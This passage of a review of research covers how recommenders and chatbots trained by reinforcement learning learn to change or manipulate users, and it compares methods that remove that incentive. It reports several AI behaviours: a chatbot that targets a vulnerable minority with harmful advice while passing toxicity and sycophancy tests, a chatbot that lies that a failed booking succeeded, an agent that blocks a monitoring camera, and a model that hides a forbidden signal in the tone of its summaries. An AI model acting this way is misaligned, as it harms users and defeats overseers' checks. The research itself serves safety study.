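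Training began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In one example, it treated two users in these different ways although their profiles and problems were almost identical except for their character traits. The profiles didn't have to describe anyone as gullible, because other cues that distinguished the two groups were enough.

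The incentive explains why a chatbot can learn to target even a small minority. If it had to treat everyone alike, encouraging harmful behaviour would please 2% of users and lose good ratings from the rest. Once it can tell users apart, it can gain ratings from the 2% without losing any from the others. With a smaller minority, the total gain would be smaller, but targeting would still raise ratings. A recommender with a detailed record of each user could have the same incentive.

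This kind of targeting is also hard to notice. Williams and colleagues gave their chatbots standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original model. Similarly, a platform that measures only average effects could miss serious harm to a few users.

Each conversation in the therapy experiment has only one reply, which the user rates immediately, so the experiment doesn't show a system investing in later reward. The chatbot's behavior is more like clickbait than like the casual user's slow conversion to hook content. Williams and colleagues prefer the term "feedback gaming" to "tampering", partly because the chatbot exploits users' existing weaknesses and doesn't need to change users in a lasting way.

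Another of their experiments comes closer. A simulated user who is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asks the chatbot for advice and then decides. Users who go ahead enjoy it and give higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Here the chatbot changes what a person does at one step and receives the reward at the next. But the result depends on the harmful choice always turning out well in the short term, an assumption Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

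Attempts to filter out bad behaviour sometimes led to a different bad behaviour. In a booking task, the chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of making one, for example by casting doubt on their travel plans.

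### Habits that form without planning

Recent simulations of compulsive use suggest that a recommender can create habits without any incentive to plan for them. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, use reinforcement learning to model the user as well as the recommender. Their simulated users decide what to do by combining two estimates of an action's value:

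Q(s, a) = β · Q_planning(s, a) + (1 − β) · Q_habit(s, a)

The habitual estimate comes from the rewards that followed the action in the past, and the planning estimate comes from the user's own model of where the action leads. A user with β near 1 mostly plans, while one with β near 0 mostly acts out of habit. Users can pursue something healthy, wait, or use social media. A brief session is rewarding, but it has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which can have unpleasant after-effects.

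Livella and colleagues simulated a bandit recommender that gets +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. They used "addicted" in a non-clinical sense, for users who chose short-term rewards too often compared with the best long-term policy.

Most users became addicted when most of the available content was addictive for them. Otherwise, they gradually left the platform for healthier activities. Few users in either group settled into moderate use. The result depended on both the recommender and the users' susceptibility to the content, which the simulation assigned in advance.

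*Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier version of the model to show how the user's own understanding affects the outcome. The recommender, again a bandit, learned which of four kinds of content a user found most rewarding and steered her towards overuse. In 900 simulations for each combination of settings, more users found the best long-term policy when planning had more weight in their decisions. When the researchers hid the healthy option from users, many more became addicted, even among those who planned.

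A myopic recommender never started the casual user's habit because hook content was unattractive at first. In these models, the content that leads to overuse is attractive immediately, so a recommender finds it just by learning what people accept, and a shorter horizon would not protect users from this kind of habit.

*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) reports a related pattern in a simulator of short-video users. The simulated users were more prone to prolonged use when they saw videos from similar categories, and algorithms that reordered the videos for variety tended to reduce prolonged use. None of these comparisons includes a long-horizon recommender, so they don't show whether planning ahead would make compulsive use worse.

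### Long-horizon learners that do not invest

Reinforcement learning doesn't always find strategies whose benefits come later. *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pantea, 2022) simulates users who start each session with a limited amount of time. Good items restore a little of that time, so a far-sighted recommender could lengthen the session by choosing them over items that match the user's interests more closely. Users might welcome this strategy.

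Pantea tested two algorithms that recommend two items at a time. FullSlateQ learns a separate value for every ordered pair, and SlateQ combines values for the individual items. The table shows their results with fixed user interests and with quickly changing ones.

| Recommender | Engagement, fixed interests | Item quality, fixed interests | Engagement, changing interests | Item quality, changing interests |
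|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 424.2 | 0.66 | 420.1 | 0.64 |
| Q-learning | 424.6 | 0.66 | 424.7 | 0.67 |
| FullSlateQ | 424.6 | 0.67 | 424.4 | 0.67 |
| SlateQ | 463.2 | 0.68 | 479.8 | 0.67 |

SlateQ increased engagement by matching topics to users' interests, but the quality of its recommendations was hardly better than that of random recommendations. Pantea concludes that the algorithms behaved myopically.

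The discount factor of 0.5 is a likely reason. It gives a horizon of about two recommendations, while a session lasts around a hundred items or more. The time a good item restores is added to the end of the session, when the extra reward has almost no weight. The possible gain was also small. With the average values in Pantea's formula, raising quality from 0.66 to the maximum of 1 would increase total viewing time by about 4%. Pantea didn't test other discount factors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same algorithms would have invested with a longer horizon.

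SlateQ got more engagement when users' interests changed than when they were fixed, while the random recommender got slightly less. Pantea attributes SlateQ's advantage to its simpler way of valuing pairs of items, but this doesn't explain why changing interests would help it. In the simulation, strong interests are more likely to grow after the user has consumed an item, which could make users easier to match. SlateQ may have followed these changes or helped cause them, and engagement figures alone can't show which.

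Williams and colleagues tried training their chatbots on conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harmful behaviour than training on one or two steps. They blame the weakness of their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. If they are right, the difficulty of long-horizon training protects users only temporarily.

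### From simulated users to real platforms

These experiments show that systems trained with standard methods can learn to influence users, given particular assumptions about how users respond. The theory could not show this. Krueger and colleagues' tests also show that setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

Simulations can't show how often systems learn to change their users on real platforms. That depends on how strongly real recommendations change people and on whether a platform's data contain enough evidence of those changes for a system to learn from. In the polarisation example, showing one opposing article was worthwhile only if it raised the user's later clicks on their own side's articles by about 2.6%. Only studies of real people can show whether an opposing article has an effect that large, or whether it raises those clicks at all.

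## Simulations: methods for removing or penalising the incentive

The simplest way to stop a recommender from investing in changes to its users would be to set its discount factor to zero, but Krueger and colleagues showed that selection among myopic learners can undo this. Myopia can also serve users badly, even if their preferences never change. Suppose people leave an app for good after the first item they dislike. Half of them like any given documentary with probability 0.99, and the other half with probability 0.1. Everyone likes a news clip with probability 0.8. The average probability of liking a documentary is only about 0.55, so a myopic recommender always shows clips, and the average user enjoys 4 items before leaving. If it showed only documentaries, half the users would leave almost at once, but the average would be nearly 50. These numbers are invented, but *Churn-Aware Recommendation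 Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) proves that in a model of this kind the best result can exceed the myopic one by an arbitrarily large factor.

Researchers have therefore tried other ways to prevent the investment, most of which keep some useful planning.

### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping. It trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If a learner gives up reward to improve later conditions in its current copy, another learner benefits.

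Their prisoner's dilemma shows how this affects selection. One learner always cooperates, which is the unwanted sacrifice in this test, and another always defects. The published rewards give these results from the second step on.

| Learner | Reward per step in its own copy | Reward per step when the two swap |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | −1 |
| Always defects | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Swapping makes the outer loop copy the defector instead of the cooperator, as the designers intended. This works if the copies of the environment don't affect each other and outnumber the steps between rounds of selection, so that no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop compares results.

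In both simple tests, swapping reduced the sacrifice to nearly the level seen in learners without an outer loop, except in a population of ten with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating, compared with 10 of 30 without it.

In the simulated news site, swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far the audience changed under population-based training. Without that training, it mainly made the recommenders learn less well. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment. All the copies start with the same users, but the audiences diverge as each recommender changes its own. Swapping then makes a recommender that has learned one audience's tastes serve another audience.

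Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later used a version of the same simulation to test swapping. Swapping slowed the recommenders' learning, so users changed less at first. But training on varied audiences also kept the recommenders from fitting one audience too closely, so they eventually became more accurate and changed users more.

A platform that rotated recommenders between groups of users would face the same divergence. Rotation would achieve nothing if a single policy served everyone, because the learner that gave up immediate reward would also receive the later benefit. Rotation also withholds credit for every delayed effect, including loyalty that a recommender earns by serving people well.

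### Scoring an action as if the user had not changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt aim to be more selective by dividing the state into a robust part, for which designers can specify a reward, and a delicate part, which the system should not use as a means to an end. A part of the state is delicate if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate influence can easily do harm). A person's political views are an example, since a designer who ranked them would be taking sides. An asset's price may also be subtle because the law forbids rewarding a system for moving it, even if the designer could easily write down that reward.

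Their path-specific objective counts an action's effects on reward except those that pass through the delicate state. In outline, the procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a default, such as a trusted policy.
2. Predict how the delicate state would develop under the default.
3. Simulate the other consequences of the action under consideration, using the predicted delicate state in place of the one the action would really produce.
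4. Train the system on the resulting reward.

For the casual user in the earlier illustration, with p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, ordinary long-horizon training favours hook content, which yields 55.4 discounted clicks against 40 for matched content. Under the path-specific objective with matched content as the default, he stays casual in the simulation. Showing hook content once is then worth 0.1 + 0.99 × 40, or 39.7, so the recommender shows matched content. If he picks up the habit from a friend, the recommender treats him as habitual and shows him hook content. The objective doesn't reward the recommender for keeping him casual or for breaking his habit.

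Farquhar, Carey and Everitt demonstrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path, next to a river. The agent has three actions.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, and the episode ends | reward 1, and the episode ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, and the episode ends |
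| Barge | the person falls in the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent evaluates the future as if the person would stay on the path. The short way is then worth nothing, so the agent takes the long way and gets 1.

In another version, the agent acts at random with probability 0.1 at each step. If it happens to barge, it finds the person in the river and deliberately takes the short way. Its average reward rises to 1.43. The researchers also evaluated the agents with a corrected score, which subtracts 11 for barging and was not used in training. On this score, the ordinary agent gets −1, the path-specific agent 1, and the path-specific agent with random actions 0.9.

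The objective does not prevent an action that affects the person if the action itself is rewarded. In the example, the path-specific agent would barge if barging itself earned a reward of 2, because it would gain even without the person's fall. The same problem arises in a feed whenever the item that gets the click now also changes the user.

### Choosing the default

The prediction of the delicate state must not depend on the action the system is evaluating, or the incentive returns. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to make this prediction. The last column gives the version they used in their recommendation test.

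| Default | How it predicts the user's later preferences | In the recommendation test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate the user under a trusted policy | Recommend articles at random |
| State baseline | Apply a rule for how preferences usually develop | Each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular with that user at every step |
| Fixed state | Assume that preferences stay as they are | Keep the preferences from the start of the simulation |

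They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a simulation accurate enough to show how the user would have developed under another policy. The state baseline requires only knowledge of the usual trend. Fixing the state requires only a record of present preferences and suits cases in which little would change anyway. If designers instead use the development that the system's own policy would cause, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

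The frozen preference model discussed earlier, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed in *Agent Incentives*, is a form of the fixed-state method. The recommender can still plan ahead, for example by spacing out similar items, if the frozen model accounts for users getting bored.

The designer also has to decide when to fix the state. The agent in the barging example avoids relying on an outdated state by taking the person's current position as fixed at each new decision. But in a feed, this makes every accidental change part of the next starting point. If watching football clips makes a user slightly keener on football, the agent takes her new level of interest as fixed at the next decision. Her tastes could narrow over a year even though the agent had no incentive to narrow them at any single decision.

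### The recommendation test

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested all three defaults in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They ran 20 environments for 2,000 steps, repeating the experiment with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a site may try to build loyalty by serving people well but should not try to change their interests.

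The recommenders still learned from the clicks of users whose interests were changing. Only the outer loop of population-based training used the path-specific objective. It scored the recommenders on the clicks they would have received if users' interests had developed under the default, rather than on actual clicks.

All three defaults reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary selection, without meaningful loss of accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. As intended, loyalty changed about as fast as before. Training took less than 15% longer because of the extra computation. The researchers plot the drift as curves but don't quantify the reduction.

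Interests still drifted under every default. They drifted somewhat even when a recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Accurate recommenders cause more drift than random ones because they show each user the same topic more often. The path-specific objective removed the extra drift caused by selecting recommenders that shift interests, but not the drift caused by good predictions.

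The two experiments support a narrower claim than the theory does, because neither applied the objective to a recommender that itself planned many steps ahead. The individual recommenders were myopic, and only the outer loop rewarded long-term effects.

### When users change without being steered

The objective makes users safe only if their delicate state is stable, meaning that actions with other aims are unlikely to harm it as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box. Pressure in the right places opens it easily, but it would stay shut if someone fumbled with it at random or even used it as a mallet.

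They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think for themselves while others push them in many directions. But they note that if the content a user finds most interesting, given her present views, also radicalises her, a recommender will radicalise her just by showing her what interests her. Nobody has a method for proving that a system is stable, although one bad example proves that it is unstable.

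How users respond makes a large difference in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025). The paper models opinions on a scale from −1, against some proposal, to +1, in favour. A platform keeps showing articles at position u₀ to someone whose own opinion is x₀. If she clicks on everything, her opinion settles at

ηx₀ + (1−η)u₀

where η depends on how strongly her own opinion holds her back. With x₀ = −1, u₀ = +1 and η = 0.25, an opponent ends up at +0.5, mildly in favour. If she gradually uses the platform less, her opinion returns to −1. The platform in this model follows no plan and gains nothing from her conversion, so no change to its incentives would protect the user who clicks on everything.

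### An effect that no experiment can isolate

Path-specific effects are also hard to measure. To score the first true-crime episode for Maria, a platform needs to know how long she would watch later videos if her record showed that she had seen the episode but her tastes had developed as if she had seen a cooking video instead. An experiment can show the episode to one group and the cooking video to another, but nobody in either group has the record from one video and the tastes from the other.

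Farquhar, Carey and Everitt state the general result that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step, however many users take part. The difficulty comes from variables such as Maria's record after the first step. The record affects later rewards both directly and through her later tastes, and only the direct effect should count.

In a simulator, a researcher can calculate the effect because she can set the record and the tastes separately. For real users, the platform has to add assumptions that it cannot test by experiment. If these assumptions are wrong, the scores will be inaccurate and the recommender may choose worse items, but the incentive will not return as long as the predicted tastes don't depend on the action.

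The method still requires observing the delicate state well enough to make a prediction, and drawing the causal diagram. Deciding which parts of a person are delicate is an ethical choice. For example, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's decision to leave loyalty unprotected would seem less harmless for a user who wants to spend less time on the site.

### Penalising shifts in preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* tries to predict, before a platform deploys a policy, how that policy would change users. It bases the prediction on logs of what earlier policies showed users and what those users chose.

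The researchers train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from her history. The logs record choices but not preferences, so a fixed formula, the choice model, converts the estimated preferences into a probability for each item on offer. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices.

To test a new policy, the researchers let it recommend items to the simulated user. They draw her choice from the predicted probabilities, add it to her history and repeat. They average many runs to estimate how her preferences would develop.

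A separate network infers a user's initial preferences from her recorded behaviour. Another model then estimates how those preferences would have changed if a recommender had chosen content at random. The researchers call these changes her natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would use the preference changes of someone who could see and weigh all the available content for herself, but no data exist on such a person. A random feed at least removes the policy's control over what the user sees, although, as Bob's case showed, natural preferences can be a poor standard.

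The training objective adds three evaluations of each item the user chooses:

r(uₜ) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(uₜⁿᵃᵗ)

Here r is the engagement value of the item, uₜ is the user's actual preferences at that step, u₀ is her initial preferences, and uₜⁿᵃᵗ is her natural preferences. The experiments weight the three terms equally. If a recommender turns a folk fan into a dance fan and then serves dance tracks, only the first term is high.

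This penalty measures the difference between an item's value to the actual user and its value to the user she was, or would have been, rather than how far her preferences have moved. When the difference is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus, so a recommender can increase its score by serving items that the original user would have liked better than the present one does. In terms of the objectives compared earlier, the sum combines real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward. The researchers describe it as a way of hedging between imperfect definitions of value.

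### What the penalty achieved

The researchers simulated users so that they could check the users' true preferences. The simulation represents preferences and items as directions on a circle. An item has an engagement value of 1 if it points the same way as the user's preferences, 0 if it is at a right angle to them and −1 if it points the opposite way. Users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy.

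All the users start near 130 degrees. They choose more predictably once they are near 80 or 270 degrees, especially 270, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. With a random feed, most users drift towards 80 degrees. The unpenalised long-horizon recommender drove them to around 270 degrees instead, and the myopic one did so to a lesser extent. The researchers say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate users, so the results don't show how common such settings are.

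They first trained the recommenders with direct access to the simulated users, which separates the effect of the penalty from errors in the learned model. The results are averages over 1,000 simulated users.

| Measure | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
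| Value by natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Judged by their initial tastes, users of the unpenalised long-horizon recommender ended up with items worth −0.08, no more than items picked at random from the catalogue. The penalty raised this value to 6.21. The same items were worth only 5.28 by the tastes users had when they received them, so by this measure the penalty was adding to the recommender's reward instead of reducing it.

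Engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%. The researchers describe this loss as slight, but few platforms would accept it voluntarily. Compared with the unpenalised myopic recommender, the loss is about 8%, so a platform that already uses a myopic system would give up much less than one that depends on long-horizon gains.

The combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but it includes the terms that the penalised recommender was trained on, so the rise mostly confirms that training worked, not that users were better off. Better evidence is that, with the penalty, users' preferences stayed closer to both their initial and their natural positions.

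### Errors in the learned user model

A real platform would have to rely on the learned model. The researchers built theirs from 10,000 simulated histories of 10 steps each, training it on 7,500 and checking it on the rest. The model predicted users' next preferences almost as well as a calculation that had access to the true rules, and it reproduced the drift under a random feed. Moderate errors in the model of how users choose did limited damage to the estimates, while larger errors made them worse. Such errors also made predictions of users' choices less accurate, so a platform could detect some of them in its own logs.

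Recommenders trained on the learned model alone gave similar results. In tests on the true simulated users, the penalty reduced engagement by about 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48, and raised the combined score from 3.36 to 15.52. The next table compares true combined scores with the learned model's estimates.

| Recommender, long-horizon | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
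| Trained on true users, penalised | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on the learned model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the learned model, penalised | 15.52 | 15.15 |

As the researchers stress, the estimates ranked the penalised recommenders higher in both cases. But the model greatly overestimated the scores of the unpenalised ones, which it is most important for a safety check to catch. A platform that set a minimum acceptable score of 7 would have approved the recommender whose true score was 3.36. One likely reason is that a manipulative policy leads users into states that the logs rarely cover.

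The logs in this test were also unusually helpful. Half came from a recommender that chose at random among narrowly focused feeds, and the other half from one that showed an even mix of content 80% of the time. The logs therefore contained plenty of data on users with nearly random feeds, which was necessary for estimating their natural shifts. Few commercial platforms would collect such data, because random recommendations reduce engagement.

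### Myopic training with a forecast

A recommender doesn't have to learn from later behaviour to take the future into account. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system maximises only the score of its present action, but the score has two parts:

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

The immediate reward rᴵ might be the number of minutes a user watches. The approval rᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer may be a person, a model trained on people's judgements, or a set of written rules.

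Suppose the app's overseer is an editor who expects the true-crime series to suit Maria and gives the first episode an approval of 3. The episode then scores 4 + 3 = 7 and beats the cooking video, which scores 6. If the editor gives outrage clips no approval, the recommender has no incentive to show them to a casual user, however many clicks they would bring later. A recommendation's score never includes later clicks, so the recommender can give up immediate clicks for a later benefit only in ways that the overseer expects to be good.

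The paper proves a matching result with causal diagrams. When the system chooses an action, it has a control incentive on the present approval but not on any later state or reward. It may therefore learn to choose items that look better to the overseer than they are.

None of the paper's three tests involves recommendation. The test closest to delayed influence uses a small grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect the reward twice. Agents with a long horizon learned to do this. An agent with a one-step horizon and an approval score pushed in a single box, as intended. The approval score was calculated from a policy that already behaved well. When random errors were added to the score, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task,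 but even with large errors, agents with some horizons performed well without blocking the camera.

Another test shows how easily the approval can go wrong. A language model first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicts the rewarded decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It didn't do this with the myopic method. But when the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the actual result of passing each summary to a frozen decision-maker, the hidden signals came back, because summaries that contained them led to better results.

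For recommenders, this means that approval must not come from observed outcomes. The session-length predictor and Mazoure and colleagues' end-of-session bonus both use forecasts based on what users later did. A recommendation that forms a compulsive habit therefore gets a high score, even though both methods look like myopic training with a forecast.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues rank kinds of approval by safety. In the safest, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. They expect it will often be better for overseers to predict how useful an action will be, assuming the system will carry on, without seeing what it does next. A more powerful forecaster, such as a prediction market, would allow cleverer strategies, but its traders might correctly predict that a manipulative action will earn a high reward without mentioning that nobody wants the manipulation.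 If the overseer waits for the real outcome, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

The method doesn't prevent harmful behaviour that is rewarded immediately, so it would not discourage clickbait unless the overseer penalised it. It also misses good strategies that no overseer would foresee. The researchers don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, where they prefer better monitoring. No later study seems to have tested it on recommendation data, so how much it would reduce engagement is unknown.

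### What a designer must know about the user

The methods need very different information, and for a platform this may matter more than their results on small simulations.

| Method | What the designer must know or assume |
|---|---|
| Context swapping | That groups of users are similar and stay similar |
| Frozen preference model or fixed state | What the user wants now, and how that affects her clicks |
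| State baseline | Also how her preferences would usually develop |
| Policy baseline | Also how her preferences would respond to a default policy |
| Penalised preference shifts | Her initial preferences, how she chooses, and how she would respond both to the new policy and to a random feed |
| Myopic training with approval | Which recommendations an overseer would expect to be good for her |

All of these methods except context swapping depend on an estimate of what a user wants or what would be good for her. Different preferences can produce the same clicks, so a platform might also survey users. But Kanwal and Tran point out that people express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, and on the order and wording of the questions. They conclude that measuring preferences also helps to form them. A frozen model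 built from ratings could therefore differ from one built from choices, even for the same person on the same day.

Overseers' forecasts avoid the need to predict how preferences change, but someone has to produce them for an enormous number of recommendations. In practice, a model would have to imitate a small sample of human judgements. The recommender could then gain approval by finding items that the model overrates.

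A platform can use a detailed user model to manipulate users as well as to prevent manipulation. The preference-shift experiments used the same learned model to train two recommenders, one with penalty terms and one without. The recommender without them drew users away from their initial preferences, even though it had never interacted with the true simulated users during training.

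## Live experiments: what long-horizon recommenders optimise on real platforms

Simulated users change however the researcher programs them to, so we have to read the companies' own papers to learn what real systems optimise. Facebook, YouTube, Spotify and the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou have all described recommenders that learn from delayed rewards and tested them on real users.

Platforms usually test a new recommender with an A/B test. They randomly assign each user to either the existing recommender (the control) or the new one, then compare the two groups' engagement. Because assignment is random, a large enough difference can be attributed to the recommender. But the existing recommender may differ from the new one in several ways, so to show what planning ahead adds, a platform has to compare a long-horizon recommender with a myopic version that is otherwise the same.

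### Rewards for coming back

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a Facebook system that decides which notifications to send to people's phones. Its predecessor estimated how likely a person was to click on a notification or interact meaningfully because of it. That estimate doesn't show whether the notification made a difference, since the person might have opened the app anyway. The new system uses Q-learning with a neural network. At each step, it either sends or drops one candidate notification. The reward rises with the person's activity on Facebook and falls with each notification sent. The system sends a notification when the value of sending it exceeds the value of dropping it by a set margin.

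Facebook reported a significant improvement in activity but did not give its size, the length of the trial or the discount factor. A graph of one test shows the new system performing about as well as the old one at first, then better as it retrained each day on data it had generated.

Before training, Facebook's software checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning by looking for at least one feature of the state that depends on the system's actions and also predicts the reward. This resembles the path test for causal diagrams, which looks for an action that affects something about the user that then affects the reward. In the theory, such a path is a warning sign, whereas Facebook's engineers treat it as a condition for going ahead. The feature may be harmless, such as the number of notifications a person has had that day. But a platform could also list the features that pass this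 check to get a rough idea of where changing users could increase its system's reward.

Kuaishou made the return visit itself the target. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, train a recommender to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the time between the end of the first session and the start of the next, T₂ the following gap, and so on. Each step is a request for six videos. The discount factor is 0.95 from one session to the next, which gives a horizon of about 20 sessions, but 1 between requests within a session. If it were 0.95 at every request, the return after a session of 50 requests would have a weight of only 0.08 when the system chose the first videos.

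Eight models predict how a user will respond to each video, for example whether she will watch it for long, like it or follow its creator. The reinforcement learner chooses a weight between 0 and 4 for each prediction, and the app shows the videos with the highest weighted sums. The learner may learn that a certain kind of user comes back sooner when predicted follows count for more than predicted watch time. It can steer people only by reweighting these eight predictions, which is much cruder than choosing a particular video for its effect on someone.

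Return times depend on many things besides the feed, so Cai and colleagues divide each actual return time by a predicted one. They also train separate policies for very active and less active users. Because a reward that arrives hours later is hard to learn from, they add a second estimate, of watch time and interactions, to the objective. Zou and colleagues' product-feed recommender, FeedRec, had combined clicks, scrolling and return time into a single reward. Kuaishou estimates the delayed and immediate rewards separately so that the frequent signals don't outweigh the rarer return-time signal.

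The live trial compared the new system with a standard method of searching for ranking weights for more than 100 days. The new system increased how often people opened the app by 0.45%, the number of daily users by 0.2% and next-day return by 0.053%. These gains are small, but Cai and colleagues say even a 0.1% increase in daily users is statistically significant on a platform of this size.

The two systems differed in several ways, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the longer horizon. A simulator built from logs gives a rough idea of that effect. Raising γ from 0 to 0.9 in a stripped-down version shortened the average return time from 2.001 to 1.961 days. Adding the other techniques shortened it further, to 1.892 days, so they contributed more than the longer horizon did in the simulator.

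Cai and colleagues treat retention as a sign of satisfaction. But a user may return sooner because she enjoyed the videos or because she finds it hard to stay away, and the reward is the same in both cases.

### Learning from what older systems showed

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system used at YouTube that adapts the REINFORCE algorithm to a catalogue of millions of videos. It is one of several systems that propose candidate videos. A separate model ranks all the candidates before the user sees any.

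Q-learning estimates the value of each action and then picks the best one. REINFORCE adjusts the policy directly, as follows.

1. A neural network summarises the user's history as a list of numbers, the state s.
2. From s, the network calculates π(a | s), the probability of recommending each video a.
3. For each logged recommendation, the system adds up the rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours. A video that the user didn't click earns no immediate reward. Call the total R.
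4. Training adjusts the network to make that video more likely in that state, in proportion to R.

In symbols, each logged recommendation contributes

R · ∇ log π(a | s)

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the change to the network's parameters that most increases the (logarithm of the) video's probability. If two videos each get a click but only one leads to an evening of watching, that one gets the larger push.

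The logs come from older recommenders, so a video they showed often appears often in the logs, and training raises its probability many times, whether or not it is good. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items worth rewards of 1 to 10. The older policy favours the worst, showing item 1 with probability 10/55 and item 10 with probability 1/55. Uncorrected training ends with probabilities proportional to reward times past frequency, so the best item gets only 4.5%, while the two middle items get 13.6% each.

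The remedy is to multiply each contribution by

π(a | s) / β(a | s)

where β is the older policy. If the new policy would show a video 3% of the time and the old one showed it 1% of the time, each logged showing counts three times. With this correction, training in the ten-item example converges on always choosing the best item. YouTube's logs mix the choices of several recommenders whose probabilities nobody recorded, so a second output of the network estimates β from the logs.

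R also depends on what the system recommended later, so a full correction would multiply together the ratios for the current step and every later one. That product varies wildly, since ten ratios of 2 make 1,024. Chen and colleagues therefore keep only the ratio for the current recommendation and cap it at about 20.

This shortcut makes it harder to learn that changing a user increases the total reward. Suppose the app gives Maria two recommendations, and the old policy followed episode one of her true-crime series with episode two only 10% of the time and with a cooking video otherwise. Based on the logs, opening with episode one is worth 4 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 6, or 10.3 minutes, compared with 12 for two cooking videos. But if the new policy would show episode two 80% of the time, opening with episode one is worth 4 + 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6, or 12.4 minutes. Training with a single ratio misses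 this at first, but it can correct the error over several rounds once the system is live, because the logs then include the new policy's follow-ups.

A further correction accounts for YouTube showing many videos at once. It multiplies each contribution by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹, where π is the video's probability and K is roughly the number of videos chosen. With K = 16, the multiplier is almost 16 for a very unlikely video, 3.3 for one with a probability of 0.1 and practically zero for one with a probability of 0.5. Training therefore stops promoting a video that is already likely to appear, which leaves room for others.

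YouTube tested each change in turn.

| Change | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training partly on data from the 5% of users who got somewhat random recommendations | +0.07% | not reported |
| Correcting for the older policies | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Also correcting for the number of videos shown | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Chen and colleagues take the rise in videos viewed as a sign that people were enjoying YouTube more, although neither this number nor viewing time measures enjoyment. They also count the next change as an improvement because viewing time went up, even though people viewed fewer videos.

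*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these gains can't be added together, since each new version became the control for the next. More importantly, both groups in every test had the same reward function. The tests show the benefit of the corrections, but none compares a horizon of 4 to 10 hours with a shorter one.

### The 2019 dispute over YouTube

The system became controversial in June 2019, when Kevin Roose described it in the New York Times as a kind of long-term addiction machine. His article, *The Making of a YouTube Radicalizer*, was about a young man who had been drawn into far-right videos. Roose reported that Minmin Chen, the lead author of the REINFORCE paper, had told a conference that the system was YouTube's most successful launch in two years and that it could lead users towards a different state instead of recommending familiar content.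 A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used the system but disputed that it was the most successful launch. He said it was meant to make recommendations more accurate by countering a bias towards popular videos.

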